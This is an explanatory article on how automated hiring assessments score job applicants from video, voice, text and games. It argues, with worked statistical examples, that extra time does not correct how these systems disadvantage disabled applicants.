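# Automated hiring assessments and disabled applicants: why extra time does not correct scores based on face, voice or behaviour

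## Automated hiring assessments and accommodations

An automated hiring assessment is software that scores or ranks job applicants from a recording, a game, a questionnaire or an application. Employers mostly use it early in hiring to narrow a large pool to the few applicants a recruiter will review closely. A disabled applicant who could do the job may still score low, for example because the software transcribes their speech incorrectly or because their face and gestures differ from those in the recordings used to build the scoring model. Vendors and employers commonly respond by offering extra time, but critics have objected since 2019 that this does not change how the software scores applicants.

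In a recorded video interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera with no interviewer present. HireVue, a Utah company and one of the main sellers of such interviews, describes the steps in its *2025 Explainability Statement*. The applicant receives an email with a link to the interview. The first screens explain that AI will score the answers and that the applicant may refuse AI scoring, and they include a button for requesting accommodations. Then a question appears and the preparation time starts. The employer can set that time from zero to five minutes or set no limit, as HireVue recommends. The applicant records an answer within the time allowed and can record it again if the employer permits retries. A typical assessment has four to six questions and two or three short games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes.

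Software then turns the speech into text and scores each answer for a competency such as teamwork or adaptability. The recruiter receives a report that compares the applicant's overall result with those of everyone else assessed for the same job. HireVue recommends showing the result as a tier (top, middle or bottom) and hiding the numerical score. The applicant then gets an email with the next step or a rejection.

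HireVue says the employer makes the decision, and recruiters can open the recording of someone in the bottom tier, but few may do so. In the *Washington Post* article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, Harwell (2019) reported that several employers mostly looked at the applicants HireVue's system ranked highest. A vice president at Hilton said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond them.

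### Kinds of assessment and how common they are

Many recorded interviews never go through a scoring model. HireVue said that most of its customers did not use its AI-based assessments (Fortune, 2021). Target had its employees watch the videos, and Atlanta's school district relied on 50 human recruiters.

Games are a second kind of assessment. HireVue's Digitspan game tests working memory, and its Portrait game uses images and adjectives to measure the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The software scores what the player does, such as the levels won and lost or the answers chosen. Personality questionnaires measure similar traits more directly. Applicants agree or disagree with statements about themselves, and the software converts their answers into trait scores.

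The best recent figures on use come from Britain, where the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a membership body, surveyed 155 employers who hired over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications in 2024–25. Over half of employers used automated systems to run some part of their testing from start to finish, but ISE (2025) found AI use "very rare". Full automation stood at 57% for numerical reasoning tests and 53% for situational judgement tests, where the applicant picks a response to a workplace scenario. AI-only systems reached 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests. A test that software marks with a fixed answer key is still an automated hiring assessment, so the figures for full automation are relevant too. All these figures cover only student recruitment.

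US figures are higher but less reliable. In August 2025 Resume.org, a résumé-building service, surveyed 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. According to HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*, 57% said their company used AI in hiring. Of those, 66% said their company used it for candidate assessments and 34% for interviews, or roughly 38% and 19% of the whole sample. The 2025 Talent Trends report from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body, puts the share of organisations using AI in recruitment at 51%. That share may cover only organisations that already use AI in personnel work, and recruitment includes job advertising and scheduling.

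A newer format, the AI interviewer, has spread since those surveys. It holds a two-way conversation and asks follow-up questions. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026) describes adoption as strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring. HireVue (2026) launched a voice-based AI interviewer in June.

### What vendors offer disabled applicants

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US disability statute, mainly protects people with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers impairments with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities. Both definitions cover far more than wheelchair users. The US Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* includes diabetes, epilepsy, deafness, autism and mental health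 conditions among its examples, and notes that a disability affects each person differently.

An accommodation, which British law calls a reasonable adjustment, is a change to a hiring process that gives a disabled applicant an equal opportunity. Extra time is one of many accommodations, and it gives the applicant longer to prepare or answer. An applicant might get two minutes to prepare instead of one, or have no time limit, but the question, the scoring model and the employer's cut-off stay the same.

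Extra time is also the accommodation that vendors most readily automate. HireVue's *ADA Compliance Steps* take applicants from the invitation email to a pop-up "Request Additional Time" button, and refer all other accommodation inquiries to the hiring company. Employers can turn this option off and handle requests themselves. TestGorilla, which sells online tests, grants 50% more time to applicants with a condition that affects memory or concentration, such as ADHD, dyslexia or autism, and asks those with other needs to get in touch. Prevue HR also offers extra time, and recommends that employers ask for documentation from a licensed professional. SHL, a large test publisher, has a wider list that includes extra time, screen-reader support and contrast options.

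Some of HireVue's options do change how applicants are scored. Its games depend on strict timing, so under its sample notice an applicant who takes extra time skips them, and that part is left out of the assessment. Some employers let applicants answer in sign language, in which case HireVue treats the recording as an unscored interview. Any applicant can also opt out of AI scoring, and a recruiter then rates the same recorded answers on the same scale. HireVue presents this opt-out as a matter of consent, separate from accommodation, so applicants looking for an accommodation may not recognise it as one.

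### Engler's argument

In October 2019, facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score on HireVue's assessment, and the words and the sound of the voice made up the rest. Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that a standard 30-minute assessment could yield up to 500,000 data points. To build a model for a particular job, the employer's current staff took the same interview, and HireVue matched their recordings with their past performance, such as sales quotas met.

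A week after that report first appeared, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Alex Engler's *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* (2019). Engler gave the example of a firm whose successful salespeople tend to speak at a certain pace or lean forward with one arm on the table. A model trained on past recordings would learn to reward those habits. A disabled applicant may be just as at ease with people but show it in a way that the recordings don't include, and so get no credit for it. Engler expected this to push such applicants towards the middle of the ranking, which is usually not high enough because most applicants for a job are turned down. Correcting this through the data would take recordings of many people with many different disabilities for each of the more than 200 models HireVue then had.

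Engler acknowledged that HireVue let disabled applicants request more time and made other accommodations at the employer's request. But he wrote that "the core problem of inferring from videos of people with disabilities remains."

That sentence combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that differences in presentation (how an applicant looks, sounds and moves while answering) lower disabled applicants' scores. Engler had no scores to show this. The salesperson leaning on the table is a hypothetical example, and how far it holds depends on the assessment product. The second claim, that extra time does not help, follows almost directly because a longer countdown does not change the weight a model gives to a facial movement. Extra time could still change how an applicant speaks or behaves by reducing pressure.

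The US Department of Justice later accepted the first claim as a real risk, warning that facial and voice analysis may exclude qualified people with autism or speech impairments. It also warns against comparing applicants with current successful employees, because employers have historically kept disabled people out of many jobs. This guidance is informal and, like Engler's article, relies on examples.

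### The withdrawal of facial scoring

Other critics doubted that facial scoring worked for anyone. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose team had reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expression, told Harwell that software detects scowls well but interprets them poorly. People scowl when they concentrate, for example. HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, replied that human recruiters were the "ultimate black box" and rejected people for their shoes. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a rights group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue.

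On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. In *Industry leadership*, the company's own post on the decision, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that language analysis had improved so much that non-verbal data added little predictive power. EPIC (2021) placed the decision in the context of its own complaint a year earlier and noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. Both the improvement in language analysis and the public criticism may have influenced the decision. The announcement included no figures on how facial scoring had affected disabled applicants, so the withdrawal does not show whether Engler was right about that effect.

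HireVue stopped analysing applicants' voices later than it stopped analysing their faces. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company was still using intonation. By March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated that its tools assessed no visual or audio aspects of the interview, including tone of voice.

### What products score in 2026

Not all other vendors followed. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* (2026) and VidCruiter's *AI Candidate Screening* both describe interview scoring that uses only what the applicant said. Interviewer.AI still scores presentation, as Harper's *Deep AI Score Breakdown* explains to its users. Recruitment Smart's AI Video Screening Platform does too, according to its listing in SAP's software store, *Streamline hiring with AI-driven video screening*.

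| Product | What the software scores, by the vendor's account |
|---|---|
| HireVue, AI-scored interviews | The transcript |
| HireVue, games | Behaviour in the game |
| HireVue, AI Interviewer's English test | Spoken language, including fluency and pronunciation |
| VidCruiter, AI Candidate Screening | The transcript |
| Interviewer.AI, Deep AI Score (Harper) | Relevance, grammar and word choice; also dress, grooming, eye contact, posture, gestures, vocal energy and facial expression |
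| Recruitment Smart, AI Video Screening Platform (SAP) | Facial expressions, tone and language |

These are the vendors' own descriptions, and sales pages can exaggerate, but Interviewer.AI's is specific. Its *Explainable AI* page describes separate models that measure eye contact, emotional state and energy level, whose outputs feed the final interview score. Harper advises applicants to avoid fidgeting, keep a steady pace and leave out "um" and "uh". An applicant with a tic disorder or a stammer may be unable to follow that advice, and more time to answer would not change that. Engler's objection still largely applies to products of this kind.

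HireVue has withdrawn facial scoring and uses no facial analysis in any product. Its AI-scored interviews do not assess voice or accent either. But the English test in its 2026 AI Interviewer scores pronunciation as a measure of language ability, so the sound of an applicant's speech again counts towards a score.

A product that scores only the transcript does not penalize a still face or an averted gaze, but disability can affect the score in other ways. The software may transcribe the applicant's words incorrectly, which is the concern in a 2025 complaint against Intuit and HireVue over a deaf applicant. The applicant may also misunderstand the question. HireVue has an outside partner check its questions for language that confuses autistic people, and extra time can help here too. Ghosh Dastidar interviewed Anna, an autistic applicant, for *The AI will see you now*, and Anna wanted extra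 time to work out what the questions meant.

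## How the score is produced

Most software that scores recorded interviews works in broadly the same way, whether it uses only the transcript or also the face and voice. The vendor gathers past recordings and labels each one with a rating or a job outcome. It then fits a formula that predicts these labels from features, which are measured quantities such as speaking rate or the use of a particular word. The software uses this formula to score new applicants. Some newer systems use a large language model instead of such a formula.

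The most detailed public account of a commercial system is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024), which describes how HireVue built and tested models that score transcripts. Four of the five authors worked for the company.

### Choosing competencies and collecting ratings

The vendor first decides what to measure and whose data to use. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 assessment vendors. Some vendors built a model from the employer's own data, some tailored an assessment to the employer without such data, and some sold ready-made assessments. The HireVue models are ready-made and cover 15 competencies that entry-level jobs commonly require. An analysis of the job determines which competencies an employer uses. For customer service agents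 at a healthcare company's call centre, they were communication, composure, dependability, problem solving and team orientation.

HireVue took its training data from recordings of real applicants in the United States. Each competency had about seven questions, with roughly 300 answers per question. Applicants generally had three minutes for each answer and used about one minute and 45 seconds.

HireVue then hired and trained 30 people with little experience of rating interviews. They watched one answer at a time and rated it on a five-point scale with descriptions of novice, intermediate and expert behaviour. At least two people rated each answer, and the average of their ratings became the label. They were told to judge only what the applicant said, but they were watching a video, so the applicant's face and voice could still have influenced them. They also rated how well the applicant communicated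 in every answer, whatever competency the question was about.

### From recording to features

Suppose an applicant for the call-centre job records an answer about staying calm with an angry customer. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text, and any word it gets wrong stays wrong in the later steps. HireVue's software then extracts two sets of features from the transcript: a record of which words appear, and 768 numbers produced by RoBERTa, an early language model. RoBERTa takes context into account, so "green" gets different values in a sentence about a car's colour and in one about environmental policy.

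HireVue first adjusted the language model RoBERTa to predict the raters' communication ratings, then used its output in all 15 models. The way an applicant communicates can therefore also affect their score for dependability or composure. In its 2025 *Complaint of Discrimination* against Intuit and HireVue, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites research in which versions of RoBERTa produced output biased against disabled people.

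The HireVue models leave out face and voice, but Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) used software to measure both in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, a university study whose models scored the Big Five personality traits from mock interviews. One program measured pitch, loudness, speech rate and small irregularities in the voice. Another measured the position of the head and the intensity of 19 facial movements, including the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. The researchers summarised each measurement over the whole interview, for example by its average and how much it varied.

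### The weighted sum

The models in both studies calculate the score as a weighted sum. With content and presentation features written separately, it looks like this:

score = b + (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) + (v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …)

- **b** is the starting value. If the features are standardised, it is the score of someone who is average on all of them.
- **c₁, c₂ and so on** are the content features, such as whether the applicant used the word "help".
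- **p₁, p₂ and so on** are the presentation features, such as loudness or variation in smiling.
- **w and v** are the weights. They set how much each feature raises or lowers the score.

A standardised feature is how far the applicant is above or below the average of the training data, measured in standard deviations. Suppose variation in smiling has a weight of 0.2, and an applicant with a facial palsy is 1.5 standard deviations below average on it. That term lowers the score by 0.3, whatever the applicant said. In a model that uses only the transcript, every v is zero.

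Some features taken from the transcript measure how much an applicant says rather than the content of the answer. In all three of Hickman and colleagues' training samples, a higher word count raised the scores for extraversion and conscientiousness. An applicant who gives a short but complete answer would score lower on both.

To find the weights, the software looks for values that bring the scores close to the labels. HireVue used ridge regression, which minimises this quantity:

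sum of (label − score)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

The first part is the prediction error. The second part is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the weights small so that the model relies less on accidental patterns in the training data. HireVue added another penalty for score differences by gender, race or ethnicity, and age. Strengthening this penalty shrinks these differences but makes the scores match the ratings less closely.

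In the models by Hickman and colleagues, the weight given to voice and face depended on the trait. Together they averaged 66% of the total weight for extraversion, 46% for conscientiousness and between 13% and 20% for the other three traits. The weights also differed widely between samples. For extraversion, the words carried 17.5% of the weight in one sample and 60% in another. Two vendors could therefore sell scores with the same name that give very different weight to face and voice.

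The last step turns the scores into a ranking. For the call-centre agents, the software scored communication in all four answers, averaged the results and combined them with the scores for the other four competencies. An employer can then set a cut-off, such as the top fifth of applicants or the top tier. A loss of 0.3 points changes the outcome only for applicants just above the cut-off, who are rejected because of it.

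### Two kinds of label

A model fitted to human ratings reproduces the raters' preferences. If they marked people down for a flat voice, a model with voice features will give a flat voice a negative weight. A transcript-only model can still pick up part of this preference if people with flat voices also tend to use certain words. Liff and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the ratings carry over into the model. There is evidence that interview ratings contain such preferences. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which US judges preferred standard American accents to international ones.

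HireVue trained its raters to avoid common biases and checked how closely they agreed. The reliability of their averaged ratings was .66, on a scale where 1 means no random disagreement. But reliability measures only agreement, so it can't detect a preference that the raters share, such as a dislike of a particular mannerism.

The other kind of label is a measure of job performance, such as sales or a supervisor's rating. It is closer to what the employer wants to know, but it can also be biased. Fabris and colleagues point out that stereotypes and personal relationships with managers affect how employees are evaluated.

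Another problem with job performance is that a company can measure it only for people it hired. If a company has rejected almost everyone who stammers, its records can't show how the rejected applicants would have done. The few it did hire may also be unusual, for example because they needed stronger qualifications to get the job.

The records give E[Y | x, hired], the average performance Y of hired people with features x. The employer needs E[Y | x], the average for all applicants with those features. The two are equal only if hired and rejected applicants with the same features would have performed equally well on average. This is unlikely if the employer also used references or later interviews, which x doesn't include. If the employer never hired anyone with features x, the model has to extrapolate from people with different features.

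Using the model can make the gap worse. Applicants with low scores don't get the job, so the next version of the model has no performance data for them either. Fabris and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which decisions at one stage of hiring shape the data for later stages.

Human ratings solve the problem of missing outcomes, since raters can watch the recording of a rejected applicant, but the ratings still reflect the raters' preferences. HireVue appears to have moved toward using such ratings. In 2019 it matched employees' recordings with their past performance, while the models in the 2024 article learned from ratings of applicants' answers.

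### Agreement with raters and prediction of performance

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the way a score is used. The evidence for automated interviews is mainly of two kinds. A high correlation with human ratings shows that the software can imitate the raters, but only a correlation with job performance shows that the score helps to find people who do the job well.

For a long time vendors published little of either. In April 2019, 13 of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed gave no information about validation on their websites. The published research has grown since then. One of the newest studies, *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026), trained a model on text, voice and video together and tested it on a public dataset and on interviews with hotel staff in southern China.

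| Study | Interviews | Features | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with later or external outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | 1,073 mock interviews with online workers and students | Words, voice, face | .40 on average; .37 when the questions were new to the model | School grades: .07 to .22 in one student sample |
| Liff and colleagues | Real applicants' answers; performance data on 1,124 people in five organisations | Words | .66 on average | Job performance: .24 on average |
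| Wang and colleagues, public data | 2,011 answers from over 300 people | Words, voice, face | .54 | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, hotel staff | 101 employees | Words, voice, face | .64 | Not tested |

In the study by Hickman and colleagues, the software's personality scores correlated with interviewers' ratings at .65 for extraversion but only .27 for emotional stability. When the researchers trained models on the participants' own descriptions of their personality, the average correlation with those descriptions was just .12. So the software was much better at reproducing the impression people made than how they saw themselves. Such a model would do little to help an applicant whose manner gives a misleading impression.

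Wang and colleagues also tested what each channel contributed. On the public dataset, the correlation fell from .54 to .44 without the text, to .46 without the audio and to .49 without the video. Presentation therefore still helps software match ratings, although HireVue has stopped using it. The study did not measure job performance, so it doesn't show that presentation helps to predict it.

The evidence on job performance comes mainly from Liff and colleagues. In their five samples, the correlations between scores and performance ranged from .20 for maintenance workers to .27 for call-centre workers. The measures of performance included supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction surveys. A correlation of .24 is useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but is weak evidence about any one of them. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the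 top half for scores would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% by chance.

The true correlation among all applicants could be higher, because employers had performance data only for employees. If low scorers had already been turned away, the remaining scores would cover a narrower range, which lowers the correlation. Liff and colleagues did not correct for this. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, considers machine scoring about as predictive as mental ability tests, at about .20 before statistical corrections and .40 after them. Any corrected figure is an estimate, because nobody has observed how the rejected applicants would have performed.

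Campion's review concludes that there is enough evidence to support the use of machine scoring, but notes that research has not yet shown that machine-scored personality predicts job performance. The case is therefore stronger for competency scores than for personality. None of these correlations are broken down by disability, so they don't show whether the scores work equally well for disabled applicants.

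### Scoring by large language models

A large language model can score an answer without a formula fitted to past interviews. The software sends it the question, the transcript and instructions, and the model returns a rating, often with an explanation. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to act as an interviewer at a named company, write about 200 words of feedback and choose one of five ratings from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire".

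In this case, there are no separate weights for content and presentation to inspect. The model's standard for a good answer comes from its general training and the instructions. The written explanation may help a recruiter, but Wang and colleagues caution that a fluent explanation may not reflect what produced the score.

A language model that scores only the transcript of an interview may still judge how the applicant speaks. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared language models' scores for interview transcripts with those of HR managers, and the scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo agreed closely with the managers'. The criteria included fluency, grammar and conciseness, so a transcript that keeps repetitions and unfinished sentences could lower the score of someone who stammers.

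Software can also describe the face and voice in words. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a transcript, written descriptions of the applicant's voice and visible behaviour, and examples of other people's behaviour with human personality ratings. They then averaged the three models' scores. The average squared error was 44% lower than that of the best alternative in one test and 17% lower in another. The method needs no retraining for a new set of questions, but the preferences of the people who rated the examples can still influence the scores.

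Language models may well prove more accurate than the older approach. Couvillion's (2025) dissertation, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, compared the two on workplace competencies. The language model's scores agreed better with other measures of the same competency, separated the competencies better and added more to the prediction of outcomes.

In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, however, a language model scored 117 people's written answers to questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The scores for the different competencies were correlated with each other and with the score for a neutral question. The model was apparently responding in part to something general about the answers, such as how well they were written. HireVue's older models have a similar problem,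 as their communication score had an average correlation of .74 with the scores for other competencies.

Scores can also be inconsistent. *Scale Collapse* tested nine recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sample answers. Of the 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire". The reliability of repeated ratings ranged from .16 to .85 across models. The correlation between GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.4-pro's rankings was only about .25, so an update to the underlying model could change which applicants advance.

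This test probably makes language models look worse than they would in a well-designed product. The answers came from a popular collection of model answers, so they may have been similar in quality and therefore harder to rank reliably. The instructions also included no detailed scoring guide. But the test shows that an employer can't assume a language model will be consistent just because it is software.

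### The case for standardised scoring

Vendors argue that automated scoring is fairer than human interviewers because it treats everyone the same. VidCruiter says its software applies the same scoring guide to every answer to a question, so the result does not depend on the reviewer or the time of day. Some independent researchers see the same potential. In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Louis Hickman, the personality study's lead author, says automated interviews could be objective and consistent.

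Automated scoring also saves time. Liff and colleagues calculate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would save 12,500 hours of work if a person took 30 minutes to rate each interview. Without the software, many employers would probably not watch every recording and would reject some applicants on their résumés alone.

The evidence for standardised questions is good. Liff and colleagues cite research in which interviewers' ratings had a reliability of .74 when they sat on the same panel, but .44 when each held a separate interview. Interviewers' ratings in structured interviews also predict job performance, with an average correlation of .32 before corrections. This is somewhat higher than the .24 for HireVue's software, although the figures come from different studies. An employer can therefore get much of the benefit by asking everyone the same questions and having people score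 the answers with a common guide.

Software seems to make scoring more consistent. Koenig and colleagues (2023) found that machine scoring of spoken answers in a job simulation was at least as reliable as human scoring. When applicants took a HireVue interview twice, about six weeks apart on average, their two scores correlated at .72. Earlier studies of human-scored interviews found correlations of about .3, but those interviews were a year apart, so the comparison isn't fair.

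The evidence that software reduces bias is weaker. In HireVue's training sample, the average difference between demographic groups was .02 standard deviations for the human ratings and .01 for the software. Both differences are tiny, so the trained raters' scores contained little bias of this kind for the software to remove. The comparison covered gender, race or ethnicity, and age, but not disability.

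Campion writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias", which is true only in the sense that a fitted formula does not get tired or take a dislike to someone. The formula can still contain the preferences of the people who rated the training data. A bad weight in a ready-made model can also affect more people than a biased interviewer does, because the model applies it to every applicant at every employer that uses the model.

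## Why applicants unlike past hires score low

A scoring model can underrate a capable disabled applicant in two ways. It may lower their score for an unusual speaking rate or a still face. Or its features may carry so little information about them that its best prediction is close to the average, which rarely passes a strict cut-off. Engler's warning that disabled applicants would end up in the middle of the ranking was about this second problem. Deleting a feature removes any penalty it causes but can move predictions even closer to the average.

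### Cues that mean something else

A model gives weight to a cue because the cue was associated with high ratings or good performance in the training data. Suppose applicants who paused less tended to get better ratings for problem solving. The pattern may be real for most people, since someone who has worked out an answer hesitates less. An applicant with a stammer pauses for a different reason, but the model applies the same weight to every pause.

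The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA in employment, gave a similar example in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022). Software that judges problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to fairly score someone whose speech impediment changes those patterns.

The applicant with a facial palsy in the earlier example lost 0.3 points. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% of applicants score above the employer's cut-off of 0.64. In an equally able group whose members all lose 0.3 points, only 3% would pass.

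An applicant's condition can also raise their score. In Hickman and colleagues' personality models, a higher word count raised the score for conscientiousness, so a condition that makes an applicant talkative could help them. But human raters probably prefer fluent speech and lively faces, and if so, conditions that reduce either will more often lower the score.

Psychologists say a test has predictive bias when it systematically underpredicts or overpredicts a group's performance. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the American Psychological Association, in its principles for personnel selection, encourages testers to look for such bias but rejects the view that fairness requires equal outcomes. To check for predictive bias, an employer has to compare predicted and actual performance among disabled employees, which is hard if the assessment has kept most disabled applicants out.

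### The pull towards the average

With no information about a stranger, the best guess of their height is the average. A good prediction moves away from the average only as far as the evidence justifies. If the features are much less informative about a few applicants than about the rest, those few will get predictions close to the average even when some of them are excellent.

Applicants unlike past hires score low partly because developers often drop features that apply to few people, since a handful of cases is too few to estimate a weight. Elstner and Potthast (2026) simulated this with made-up data in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The remaining features covered 93.5% of what was relevant about people in the majority, but only 70.8% for a small group. For example, a disabled applicant who has recruited and managed their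 own care assistants has experience of supervising staff, but a model that keeps only common words and phrases may give them no credit for it.

Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, show how severe the result can be with an example in which a model ranks 12,000 applicants for 500 college places. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 applicants in the majority group, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest a 1% chance. It has little information about the other 2,000 and gives each of them a 10% chance. Admissions staff who work down the ranking fill every place from the majority group's top 1,000 and admit no one from the minority group, although about 200 of its members are qualified.

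These predictions are correct on average, since 10% of the minority applicants are qualified. Ranking applicants by their predicted chance of being qualified also finds the largest number of qualified people for a given amount of reviewing. But a qualified person in the minority group has no chance of being selected, purely because the model has less information about them.

### A worked example

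The same thing happens with scores on a continuous scale. Call applicants familiar if they resemble the people in the training data and unfamiliar if they don't. Let ability follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score S is the best estimate of ability from the features:

S = E[ability | features]

Such estimates vary less than ability itself, because the features explain only part of the differences between people:

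variance of ability = variance of S + average variance the features leave unexplained

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar applicants and 0.25 for unfamiliar ones. The features then explain 0.5² = 25% of the variance in ability in the familiar group, but only 0.25², or about 6%, in the unfamiliar group. Both groups have a mean score of 0, so there is no average penalty. The pass rate is

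pass rate = 1 − Φ(cut-off ÷ standard deviation of S)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For familiar applicants, a cut-off of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and 10% pass. For unfamiliar applicants the same cut-off is 2.56 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.5% pass. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, that is 100 people against 5.

Being unlike past hires lowers the chance of passing most for the most able applicants. In the top tenth for ability, about 32% of applicants who resemble past hires pass, compared with about 1.5% of those who don't.

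How much the pull towards the average matters depends on the cut-off:

| Familiar applicants who pass | Unfamiliar applicants who pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% |

An employer that rejects only the bottom fifth would favour applicants unlike past hires, because few of them get very low scores. The score harms them when employers use it to pick a small top group, as several HireVue customers described doing in 2019.

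These pass rates depend on the ratio between the two standard deviations, not on their size. HireVue's scores had an average correlation of .24 with job performance. If the correlation for unfamiliar applicants were half that, and the scores were best estimates of performance, the pass rates would match those in the table.

The scores of applicants unlike past hires can also shift downward. If each of these applicants lost 0.3 points in this way, only about 1 in 12,000 would pass the cut-off of 0.64.

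### When a real model behaves differently

The example assumes bell curves, equal ability, equal average scores and one cut-off for everyone. It also assumes that the model makes cautious predictions when it has little information, which many models don't do.

A weighted sum cannot detect that an applicant is unlike the people in the training data. If someone is four standard deviations below average on a feature with a weight of 0.2, they lose 0.8 points, even if nobody in the training data was that far from the average. The penalty in ridge regression shrinks all the weights, but it does not adjust for how unusual an applicant is. In these models, a measured difference shifts the score. Scores are pulled towards the average when an applicant's strengths lie in things the features don't record.

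Neural networks may make less extreme predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy images or drawings in place of photographs. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a model that minimises squared error, that guess is the average label. The researchers found that unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the patterns in the network's weights and so produced weaker signals inside the network. As a result, fixed values learned in training dominated the output.

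This supports Engler's prediction only indirectly, because none of the datasets involved job applicants. Seven contained images and one contained product reviews. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs altered to fool the network.

Scores can even vary more among applicants unlike past hires. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a selector who sees each person's true quality plus random error and picks the people with the highest estimates without allowing for the error. If the error is larger for one group, that group's estimates vary more, and more of its members get very high estimates by luck. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. A cut-off that passes 10% of the first group passes about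 16% of the second.

A selector who knows how large the errors are would give less weight to the noisier estimates, which again puts the candidates with those estimates at a disadvantage. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites a result that such a selector under-represents the group with noisier estimates whenever fewer than half of the candidates are selected. The idea goes back to the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who used uncertainty about individuals to explain racial and gender inequality.

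So a vendor can't tell from general theory which way its model errs. To find out, the vendor would have to look at both the average and the spread of disabled applicants' scores, and check the scores against another measure of ability.

### Whether more training data would help

Adding recordings of disabled people to the training data can reduce the pull towards the average, because the model can learn which features correlate with ability in people it previously had little data on. It does less to reduce the shift, at least in a simple model.

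A weighted sum gives each feature the same weight for every applicant. Suppose that smiling should have a weight of 0.2 for 95% of applicants and a weight of 0 for the other 5%, who have conditions that affect the face. Even if the training data include both groups in these proportions, the fitted weight will be about 0.17 to 0.19, depending on how much less the smaller group smiles. An applicant in that group who smiles 1.5 standard deviations less than average would still lose more than a quarter of a point.

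A more flexible model could learn to give smiling little weight when other features suggest facial palsy. But it would in effect be inferring disability from the recording, which many applicants would not want. The labels also have to be fair, because otherwise training on more recordings will only make the model reproduce the raters' preferences more reliably.

Collecting enough data is also a problem. HireVue's published models were trained on about 300 answers per question. If a condition affects 1 in 100 applicants, a random sample of that size would include about three people who have it. A random sample would need around 30,000 recordings per question to include 300 of them.

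A vendor could pay disabled people to record answers and have raters score them, rather than rely on chance to include them in its data. Ready-made models make this more practical than it was in 2019, when HireVue had more than 200 job-specific models. HireVue's published set of ready-made models covers 15 competencies with about seven questions each, so one collection of recordings could serve many employers. For models that predict job performance, the vendor would instead need data from enough disabled employees in each job.

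Disabilities vary widely, which limits how much any collection of recordings can help. Two people who stammer may differ in where they pause and how often, and someone may stammer and also have a tic disorder. Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM quoted by Brookings, called it a "fundamental limitation" that AI assesses people by their apparent similarity to others. More recordings would help people with fairly common conditions that look or sound alike from one person to the next, but would help much less with rare conditions and unusual combinations.

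More data also can't replace information that was never recorded. Rastogi and Joachims give the example of applicants who have no advanced-course grades because their schools didn't offer the courses. A larger sample of such students would not show which of them would have done well. Similarly, if a model relies on facial movement and an applicant's face hardly moves, that feature provides no information about their ability.

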